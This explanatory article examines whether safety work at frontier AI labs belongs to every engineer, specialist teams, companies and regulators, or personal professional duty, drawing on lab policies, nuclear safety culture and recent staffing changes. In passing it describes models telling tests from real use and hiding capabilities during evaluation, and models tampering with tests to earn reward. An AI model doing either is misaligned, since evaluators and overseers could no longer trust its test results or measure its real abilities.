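# Whether safety work is part of technical staff's role at frontier AI labs

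## What counts as safety work, and what a role is

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, train, test and ship the models, and only some of them have "safety" in their job title. Safety work is any work meant to prevent harm from a model, from years of research on controlling it to a message telling a colleague that a test result looks strange. All five companies have published policies for handling dangerous models. People disagree about whether carrying out these policies is part of every engineer's job, the job of a specialist team, the responsibility of the company and the governments that regulate it, or a matter of each professional's own sense of duty.

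### From training to release

In initial training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Engineers then refine it in post-training by showing it examples of good answers and running reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts.

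A company's own staff usually use a model before the public does. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what a model can reach. Once staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and monitors it closely. After release, the main concern is misuse and misbehaviour across the whole user base.

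Staff with no safety title make consequential choices all along this path. An engineer who assembles training data decides whether detailed papers on dangerous pathogens stay in. Whoever writes the scoring program for coding tasks decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a model can earn its reward by tampering with the test instead of fixing the code. Whoever configures a training job decides whether it can reach the internet. That last choice disrupted research at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company paused research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the episode and estimates that the company's new monitoring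 uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitors, which leaves less for research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. The head of a lab has an obvious interest in believing that careful builders make AI safer, but the examples above bear out at least the part of his claim about builders.

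### The kinds of safety work

Labs divide safety work in roughly the following way, though each company draws the lines a little differently.

| Kind of work | What it consists of | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Finding ways to make models behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight | A research team, whose methods the people running training then apply |
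| Evaluations | Structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, often before release | An evaluation team, sometimes with outside testers |
| Safeguards | Filters, access rules and monitoring that block or catch misuse | A safeguards team |
| Security | Protecting research systems and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering | A security team designs the controls, and everyone works under them |
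| Compliance with the safety policy | Running the required tests, writing the required reports, getting approval | A named officer or committee, plus anyone whose work the policy covers |
| Raising concerns | Telling someone with authority that something looks wrong | Anyone |

Even when a kind of work has its own team, as security does, ordinary engineers do some of it. The security controls that Anthropic planned in October 2024, recorded in its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), include mandatory code review for production systems and a rule that anyone who wants access to model weights must justify it and get another employee's approval. A product engineer who reads a colleague's code carefully before approving it is doing security work, because careless approval weakens the safeguard.

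OpenAI went further with the monitoring system it described in August 2026. When automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the research teams along with the safety and security teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes stopping a run an assigned task for people whose main job is to make models better.

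The reporting provisions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies allow staff to raise concerns but don't require them to. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, staff can report a possible breach of the policy by name or anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and one option is an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to protect them from retaliation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the policy or about how the company implements it.

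### What a published safety policy contains

The evaluation group METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies, twelve companies had published one. Usually, if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the policy requires the company to have stated protections in place before it goes further.

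OpenAI's framework, for example, concerns "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets thresholds for each area of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one.

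Every model that the framework covers goes through automated evaluations, and experts can follow up with slower and more expensive studies. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a report, along with any "noteworthy observations" that should affect how people interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

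At Anthropic, internal experts draft a periodic risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the same risk anyway. The officer also makes judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies, which affect everyone lower in the company.

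The twelve policies cover similar topics but differ in what they commit to. METR found that all of them included safeguards on release and some form of internal or external accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for stopping a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capability during testing. METR counted an older version of Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

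Thresholds sometimes affect how companies develop models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed a model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. Early evidence that Astra might reach that level, together with the Hugging Face incident, had already led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a second document to show how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. How faithfully companies have followed their policies is a separate question, with its own evidence.

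All of these rules apply to scores, reports and approvals, which leaves much of the daily work uncovered. For instance, OpenAI requires the report to its advisory group to include noteworthy observations, but the requirement doesn't specify whose job it is to notice them.

### Task, answerability and blame

"Safety is everyone's responsibility" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often switch between meanings. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes eight notions of responsibility, drawing on the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Michael Davis. The most useful for technical staff are responsibility as task, as answerability and as blame.

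Responsibility as *task* means having a job to do, usually by oneself. It describes who has been given what, and need not carry any moral obligation. Responsibility as *answerability* means owing an explanation to other people, who may ask for one's reasons and judge them. Responsibility as *blame* concerns whether a person deserves criticism or resentment for something that has already happened.

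Ordinary people also seem to distinguish having a task from being to blame. Lima and colleagues ran two survey experiments, with 200 participants each, about human and AI agents involved in bail decisions. In the answers, task clustered with obligation, authority and having the necessary skill, while blame clustered with praise, liability and having caused the outcome. The result supports the distinction in general, but bail decisions are so different from model launches that it is weak evidence of how engineers apply the distinction to themselves.

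Blame and accountability have different conditions. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, list five that philosophers have thought necessary for blame: the person is a moral agent, helped to cause the harm, knew enough, acted freely and did something wrong. Being assigned to prevent the harm is not one of them, so a person can deserve blame for a harm that it was never their job to prevent. Lima and Cha do tie accountability for an outcome to an assigned role of bringing it about or preventing it. They also point out that causation and knowledge are hard to establish for developers of AI systems, because the systems learn and behave in ways nobody fully foresees.

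Organisational researchers also distinguish between in-role work, which a worker believes the job requires, and extra-role work, which the same worker regards as voluntary. These perceptions may not match the contract. Two engineers with identical job descriptions can disagree about whether a careful code review is part of the job or a favour to colleagues or the company. Their views may depend on safety climate, the term researchers use for workers' shared perception of what leaders reward when safety and speed conflict.

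### A launch in two days

Suppose a lab will release a new model in two days. An engineer who works on the systems that serve the model to customers, and has never belonged to a safety team, opens the shared evaluation results to look up an unrelated figure. The new model has scored lower on a test of hacking skill than the weaker model it will replace.

The score is far below the company's danger threshold, so the model has passed. The written policy sets out what happens when a score is too high but has no rule for one that is oddly low. The explanation may be dull, such as a broken test or a model that refused half the questions, or it may be worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If something like that happened here, the true score could be above the threshold. Running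 the test again properly would take three days.

If responsibility means an assigned task, the engineer has no responsibility to do anything about the test results. Running and interpreting evaluations is the evaluation team's job, and that team has signed off. The engineer's task is to have the servers ready, and time spent on another team's results leaves less time for that. This would change only if the company had told all staff to report anomalies, and then the engineer could complete the task by sending a single message.

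Answerability requires more of the engineer. If the model later helps someone break into a hospital network, an investigator may well ask who had seen the score and what they did about it. "It wasn't my test" is a reason, but a weak one. To have a good answer, the engineer needs to tell someone who owns the result, in writing and early enough for that person to act. Answerability doesn't oblige the engineer to find the cause or delay the launch, and nobody will expect the engineer to justify the decision to launch, which belongs to the executives who approved it.

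Blame is the hardest to settle. The engineer is a moral agent and acts freely unless a manager has made speaking up dangerous. Silence would be one of many causes of whatever followed. The knowledge condition gives reasons both for and against blame, because the engineer does not know that the model is dangerous but does know that the result makes no sense, which is more than a colleague who never opened the page can be expected to know. Whether silence would be wrong is the question in dispute.

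An engineer can also be to blame for doing too little after sending the message. If the head of evaluations replies, "Known issue, go ahead", and gives no reason, the engineer has done everything that task or answerability could demand. But an engineer who still thinks there is a real chance of serious harm may deserve blame for stopping there, and may have to press for an explanation or use the company's formal channel for reporting safety concerns. How much more they must do depends on how bad the harm could be and how much reason they have to suspect it, and a job description doesn't specify either.

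The engineer will probably send the first message promptly if they see following up on an odd safety result as part of their job. If they see it as a favour to another team, they might mean to send the message but forget, with two days to go and the servers not ready.

People who have thought about cases like this tend to hold one of four views. The first is that safety is part of everyone's job, so the engineer should follow up the odd score as part of their role. The second is that safety needs specialist teams with real authority, so the engineer should pass the result on and the evaluation team should be able to stop the launch. The third is that the company and the state are responsible, and should have built rules and checks that would catch the problem whether or not the engineer spoke up. The fourth is that researchers and engineers have a personal duty as professionals, which applies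 here even if the company has assigned the task to somebody else and would rather not hear about it.

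## The view that safety is everyone's job

People who think safety belongs in every role argue that most hazards begin as ordinary engineering choices. For example, an engineer who writes a careless scoring program can teach a model to tamper with tests, though nobody at the lab would have called that task safety work. The person who makes such a choice is also likely to notice the problem first, because they know what they changed and what they expected to happen. A separate safety team gets involved later, when the model already exists, the launch has a date, and fixing a problem means undoing a colleague's work. They conclude that a lab can catch problems early only if everyone treats looking for them as part of the job.

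The claim about origins is the hardest part of this argument to dispute. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, describes a model that allocated extra healthcare to high-risk patients. Its developers used past spending on care as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so this one choice of variable made the model underestimate their needs.

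The same case weakens the claim that the people making a choice see the hazard first, because these developers were explicitly worried about bias and still missed it. People close to a decision have a chance to notice a hazard, but they also need time and some idea of what to look for. Nor does a safety team have to arrive late, since a lab can bring it in at the design stage. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that everyone must do some safety work. It doesn't follow that a lab can do without specialists, though people sometimes use the slogan to argue that it can.

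### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

The nuclear industry came to a similar view after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. According to Kroll and colleagues, the plant postponed a planned safety test until late at night to keep supplying factories rushing to meet end-of-quarter quotas. The delay left the reactor in a hazardous condition that the late shift didn't recognise. The operators insisted afterwards that they had followed established procedures.

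The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the Chernobyl accident. Its later report *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4, defines the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure safety issues get the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. The group thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It said workers should ask themselves before starting a task whether anything about it is unusual, what could go wrong and what other people are responsible for. If a problem comes up, they should stop and think, get help if they need it, and take no shortcuts.

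Most of INSAG-4 describes what employers must do to make this possible. Training has to cover the consequences of mistakes as well as the steps of a procedure. Control room staff retrain on simulators, using problems that operators have faced, and crews prepare for complicated maintenance with mock-ups or video recordings. Managers must not tie rewards to output alone. They should encourage people to report their own errors and avoid punishments that would lead people to hide mistakes, though they may still discipline gross negligence. When a restart is late for safety reasons, managers should discuss the delay with staff, so that staff can see that safety comes before the schedule.

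INSAG-4 calls for everyone to be dedicated to safety, but it also contains two requirements that the slogan leaves out. Large organisations must have an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety practices and reports to senior management. Managers must also write down each person's responsibilities in enough detail to prevent ambiguity, then check the whole set for omissions, overlaps and "problems of shared responsibilities".

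INSAG-4 records the agreed judgement of a group of experts. The group didn't compare accident rates at plants with and without these practices, and it expected every operator to protest that it already did all of this. Eleven years later, the foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG-15* (2002) treated winning the workforce's commitment as being as important as engineered safeguards and formal management systems. That shows how far the idea had spread, but doesn't measure its effects.

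### High-reliability organisations and software

Researchers call organisations "high-reliability" when they keep strong safety records even though some of their technology is unreliable. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations treat small irregularities as warnings and value maintenance work. They spread safety duties widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. They also rehearse failure through exercises such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. This makes it acceptable to voice doubts that people would otherwise keep to themselves.

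Software companies have their own version, called site reliability engineering, which aims to keep large online services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an agreed amount of failure allowed for a service. Leaders set thresholds in advance, and when a service breaches them, engineers can delay new features without having to argue the case afresh. Executives can usually overrule them, but the process makes this deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. This is probably the most useful precedent for an AI lab, because it developed among the same kind of engineers under the same pressure to release products. The problem it addresses is easier, though, because an outage hurts the company that causes it, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

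Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something a company can install. A training course or a speak-up policy changes little if managers can ignore what people say. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure. People at both the contractor and NASA heard them but went ahead under pressure to launch. Kroll and colleagues care most about whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive. Their evidence comes largely from studies of disasters, which can show how a warning failed but not how often organisations with similar cultures avoided disaster. Still, their advice to agree on the rule in advance doesn't depend on knowing that rate.

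### Eight interviews with practitioners

There is less evidence about how this works among people who build AI. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight practitioners for half an hour each about how they look for hazards, meaning ways a system might cause harm, before a product is released. Four worked in industry, including the safety lead at a large autonomous vehicle company, three were consultants to industry and one taught AI software engineering. The researchers had approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and suspected that few agreed because talking about known risks can create legal liability. None of the eight was recruited as frontier lab staff, and such a small group of volunteers can show what sometimes happens but not how common it is.

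Some interviewees had seen companies make safety thinking part of everyone's job. Culture helped, and so did judging success by more than sales. One interviewee had worked at a company where any employee could submit a paper describing a possible failure and receive a bonus if it later occurred. This gave people a reason to write hazards down, but the author presumably got nothing if a colleague read the paper and fixed the problem.

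The interviewees also described how the idea fails in practice. One said that all employees were expected to consider safety, then mentioned that the team's designer usually missed the hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title." A systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from the safety team because they thought the team wasn't "technical enough". This supports the argument that outsiders learn of problems late, but it also shows builders withholding what they know. At one company, staff liked a new method of hazard analysis but found it too complicated for their schedule. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later blame them for having known. Companies mostly did formal analysis in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, where they had no choice.

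### xAI in February 2026

Elon Musk made the bluntest statement of this view by the head of a frontier AI lab as xAI was losing senior staff. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. About a week later, two co-founders announced their departures within roughly a day of each other: Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety (Nolan, *X-odus*, 2026). At least six other researchers had left in the preceding weeks, and half of the 12 founders had now left. On 11 February Musk told staff that xAI would have four divisions: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and an AI software project called Macrohard. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). The organisation chart he posted on X showed no safety team.

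Two former employees then spoke anonymously to The Verge, a technology news site, about xAI. One said that the company had let its safety team go and that little review of its models remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. He called safety "a dead org". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", a remark Tangermann repeats in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. The second source also said that engineers pushed changes straight into the live product, for a long time with no human review, and that people survived at xAI by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

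Several outlets carried these serious claims, but they all rest on two anonymous people who spoke to one publication. Basic filters are also not quite "zero safety". Nolan notes that xAI said it had changed Grok to block non-consensual sexual images after a scandal over them, so someone was doing some safeguards work. The reasons for the founders' exits are even less clear. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported that Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". Ba publicly thanked Musk when he left.

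Musk more or less agreed with critics who said xAI had no safety team. When a blogger posted extracts from the Verge article on X, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that xAI didn't need a "fake department with no power" to soothe outsiders. He said that Tesla has no safety team and makes the safest car, and that SpaceX has none and makes the safest rocket, with a Dragon capsule that NASA trusts above any other to carry astronauts. The blogger reproduced the exchange in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) and pointed out that Musk hadn't addressed the claim that engineers pushed work straight to production.

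The statement about SpaceX is very hard to reconcile with American law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *System safety program*, a company with a launch licence must maintain a safety organisation. For every launch, it must name a safety official who can examine all ground and flight safety operations, independently checks whether staff follow the safety rules, and has direct access to the mission director. The director must ensure that all the official's concerns are addressed. Falcon 9 flights need such a licence, as the reference site PolicyRisk explains. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already contained a similar rule. The current rule concerns public safety, so it doesn't show how SpaceX organises crew safety. The blogger says that SpaceX also has flight safety and mission assurance teams, but gives no source.

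The evidence about Tesla is thinner on both sides. The blogger's counterexample is its Environmental, Health & Safety team, but departments with that name usually look after workers and sites, and Musk was talking about cars. The rebuttal to "safest car" is even weaker, since it consists of asking four chatbots, three of which named Mazda and one Volvo.

Musk may have meant that the engineers who design a rocket make it safe, and that no department can do it for them. That is reasonable for rockets, but SpaceX's engineers also answer to a regulator that limits the expected number of casualties per launch, and they find out within minutes when a rocket fails. An engineer at an AI company can push careless changes to a model for months without learning that anything was wrong. According to *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, a summary of a longer paper, people in the field don't agree on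 what the risks are. It adds that many of the risks are rare or lie in the future, so checklists and drills don't fit them well, and that the harm often lands on people other than those responsible.

By the end of March the rest of xAI's founders had also left, The Next Web (2026) reported. In June a former engineer sued xAI, alleging that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If he proves this, it would damage Musk's position more than the lack of a safety department does, because a company can hardly make safety everyone's job if it fires people for raising concerns. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July Musk called for rival labs to review one another's most advanced models before release.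 So he does see a use for checks by people who didn't build the model, at least when those people work at rival labs.

### Shared by all, performed by none

The main objection to this view is that nobody performs a duty that everyone shares. Each person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The best-known evidence is an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and a recording made it sound as if one of them was having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

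The figures don't quite support the slogan, however. Suppose five real people had been listening, each deciding independently and with a 31% chance of acting. The chance that none of them would act is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16%, compared with 15% for a single listener. On these numbers, adding four people barely changes the chance that someone acts, but that chance is still about 84%. Help was even more common in a study of real conflicts. Richard Philpot and colleagues, in *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. The more bystanders there were, the more likely it was that someone would step in.

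How far this carries over to an AI lab is uncertain. Colleagues know one another and will meet again, which should make them more willing to act than strangers. But *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011), which pooled decades of experiments, found that the presence of others discouraged people less when the emergency was plainly dangerous, and an odd number in a spreadsheet isn't plainly dangerous. Colleagues also don't decide independently. If they can all see that the evaluation team has approved a result, they all have the same reason to keep quiet, so adding more readers helps very little.

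Defenders of the view reply that the objection applies only to a badly organised version of it, and that diffusion of responsibility mostly goes away when each person has a named duty. *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Thomas Moriarty, 1975) reports a test of something close to this on a New York beach. A researcher left a radio on a blanket and walked off, and an accomplice then stole it. When the researcher had asked a stranger sitting nearby to watch the things, 19 out of 20 tried to stop the thief, compared with 4 out of 20 when the researcher had only exchanged a few words with them.

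A named duty is of little use if the person can't act on it, so the reply must also include authority to stop work. The launch rules provide both. Everyone at a launch company may care about safety, but one official has the job of raising problems and the director has to deal with them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for research teams that receive a monitoring alarm has the same structure. The reply is convincing, but it changes the view. A lab that has written down who must notice what, who hears about it and who can halt the work has something close to INSAG-4 and quite far from what Musk described.

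### The launch, on this view

On this view, following up on the oddly low hacking score in the launch example is as much a part of the engineer's job as having the servers ready.

At a lab that relies on the slogan alone, this may not happen. Dozens of people could open the same page, see that the evaluation team has signed off, and each assume that someone closer to the test has already asked.

A lab that had copied the nuclear industry would have prepared for this moment. The engineer's training would have covered the possibility that a low score means the model recognised the test and held back. The engineer would know whom to tell, and that person would have to answer. The lab could also borrow from site reliability engineering and have a rule that an unexplained safety result holds the launch until its owner explains it in writing, so the engineer would not have to win an argument with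 the people who want to ship. An executive could overrule the hold, but would have to sign for the decision and go through a review afterwards.

Under such a rule, the launch slips unless the owner can explain the score without rerunning the test, because there isn't time to rerun it before the launch date. Some launches will slip because of a broken test, and staff who have seen that happen a few times may hesitate to report the next strange score. Managers would have to accept false alarms as normal, much as INSAG-4 asks plant managers to accept late restarts. They would also need somebody who can tell a broken test from a model that is hiding what it can do, and the engineer who runs the servers almost certainly can't.

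## The view that safety needs its own teams with authority

The argument for separate safety teams starts from a shortage of expertise. Few engineers could tell a broken test from a model that is hiding what it can do. A good evaluator knows how to get a model past its own refusals, what a determined attacker would try next, and which patterns of failure look deliberate. People learn this by doing the work for years, and an engineer whose main job is keeping servers running won't learn it in a training course.

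Specialists also need protected time for safety work. Safety studies often lack the fixed deadlines that launches have, so a person assigned to both usually puts the launch first. A team with its own staff, budget and computing power can continue slow work while the rest of the company is rushing.

A manager whose bonus and promotion depend on shipping products is the wrong person to decide whether a product is safe to ship. Test results are often ambiguous, and even an honest manager who badly wants to launch will find the harmless explanation more convincing.

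People who recognize a danger can do little about it without authority. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger, for example, were overruled. Supporters of this view conclude that a lab needs a group that can delay or stop a release and doesn't answer to whoever is responsible for shipping.

This is a good argument for some separation, but a separate group would have its own bias. If its members are blamed for accidents but not for delays, they will find the alarming explanation more convincing. Supporters can reply that a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay, because a lab can release a delayed model next week but can't take back help that a released model has already given to an attacker. This reply is strong when delays are short and dangers are severe, but much weaker as a defense of a veto over every product change.

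### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind could adopt it.

The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. At a research lab, responsibility would start with the research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects, and rise through middle managers to an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting the top job between executives, because that can dilute responsibility. First-line managers have to find out what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, and reduce the risk. For example, they might retrain the model on carefully chosen data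 or let customers use it only through an interface the company controls. They also have to obey the law and tell the board how much risk remains.

The second line supplies expertise that the builders lack. Its staff draft policies, train researchers and advise on difficult cases. They also monitor whether the builders' precautions work, and challenge the builders if they don't. Schuett would put a risk management team in the second line, along with legal and compliance staff. A chief risk officer would be responsible for the whole process and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

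Internal audit is the third line, and it checks the other two. Auditors might look for ways that researchers could get around a policy, or bring in a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to look for missed risks. They work independently of management and report to the board. Schuett thinks directors need this help because most are part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them. A board with its own source of information can act on it, even by replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety.

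Under this arrangement, builders therefore can't hand safety over to specialists. They are responsible for the risk because they are closest to it, and the second line helps and challenges them. However, Schuett assigns this responsibility to managers and research leads, so an ordinary engineer's share of it depends on what those people delegate.

Schuett's plan also gives safety teams less authority than many of their supporters want, since a lab could follow it closely and still have no safety team able to stop a launch. The second line challenges management but has no veto, and it includes lawyers only if they advise without deciding. Schuett also doesn't want a lab's existing technical safety or ethics team to become the second line, because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management.

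There is little evidence that the arrangement works, though many companies use it. It spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew of the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerned only internal audit and measured perceptions of risk. It came from a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did.

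Schuett reviews objections to the model's use in banking, where critics say second-line staff often worked too closely with the people making money and came to share their appetite for risk. They say many also lacked the skill to challenge the first line's work, or didn't realise that they saw only what the first line chose to show them. These problems could easily recur at an AI lab, where the people who best understand a new model are usually the people who trained it.

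### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI once promised a safety team the protected resources this view calls for. In 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to make AI safe once it is smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, as Olson (2026) recalls in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column reprinted by Mint.

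Both leaders left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders over priorities. But Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported both statements.

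More people left that summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16, which he attributed to individuals giving up. In October, Miles Brundage, who led work on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI, also left, and the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work went to the new chief economist, and Brundage didn't specify where the other staff would go.

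OpenAI started a smaller team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. By February 2026 the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, which made safety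 work harder to coordinate. He said publicly that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Wired first reported both remarks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) repeats them.

Most recently, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes an apology for repeating the claim and says the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold separate responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI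 says the leaders for these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, so at least one person still oversees them all.

Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left that summer, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports these exits alongside those of the chief revenue officer and other senior executives. One of its sources called the wider clear-out overdue and blamed underperformance. People leave companies for many reasons, and resignation posts and new organisation charts are not good evidence of how carefully anyone tested a model.

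The teams also did very different jobs. Superalignment was a research group and Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission, so closing them probably reduced the time set aside for safety work without removing a check on launches. Preparedness was much closer to such a check, so the dispute over its status matters more.

Chen's reason for integrating the work is serious because it answers the complaint that safety teams arrive too late. But earlier involvement doesn't determine who has the authority to say no. When Chen announced the change, Jain was to report to Glaese, whose job covers both research and safety, so one executive could settle a disagreement between research and safety before anyone outside research heard of it. In Schuett's terms, OpenAI moved part of its second line of defense inside the first. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also reviews the work, but the company's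 leaders can reject its advice.

### Counting safety staff

Outsiders have tried to measure labs' commitment to safety by counting the people who work on it. When the labs wouldn't give her figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, at most 3.4% of the labs' combined staff of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, nearly a third.

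Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. According to the version in Mint, it interpreted this generously. It considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and included safety fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. These choices raise the count, and some don't fit the description "full time" well. But the search would miss anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety, as well as the safety work that other engineers do as part of building a model. Nobody outside the labs can tell whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger.

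OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but declined to give a better one. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. Google DeepMind said safety had always been a top priority and that an extensive team contributed to it across the company. xAI didn't reply. Its owner had dismissed the idea of a safety department the month before.

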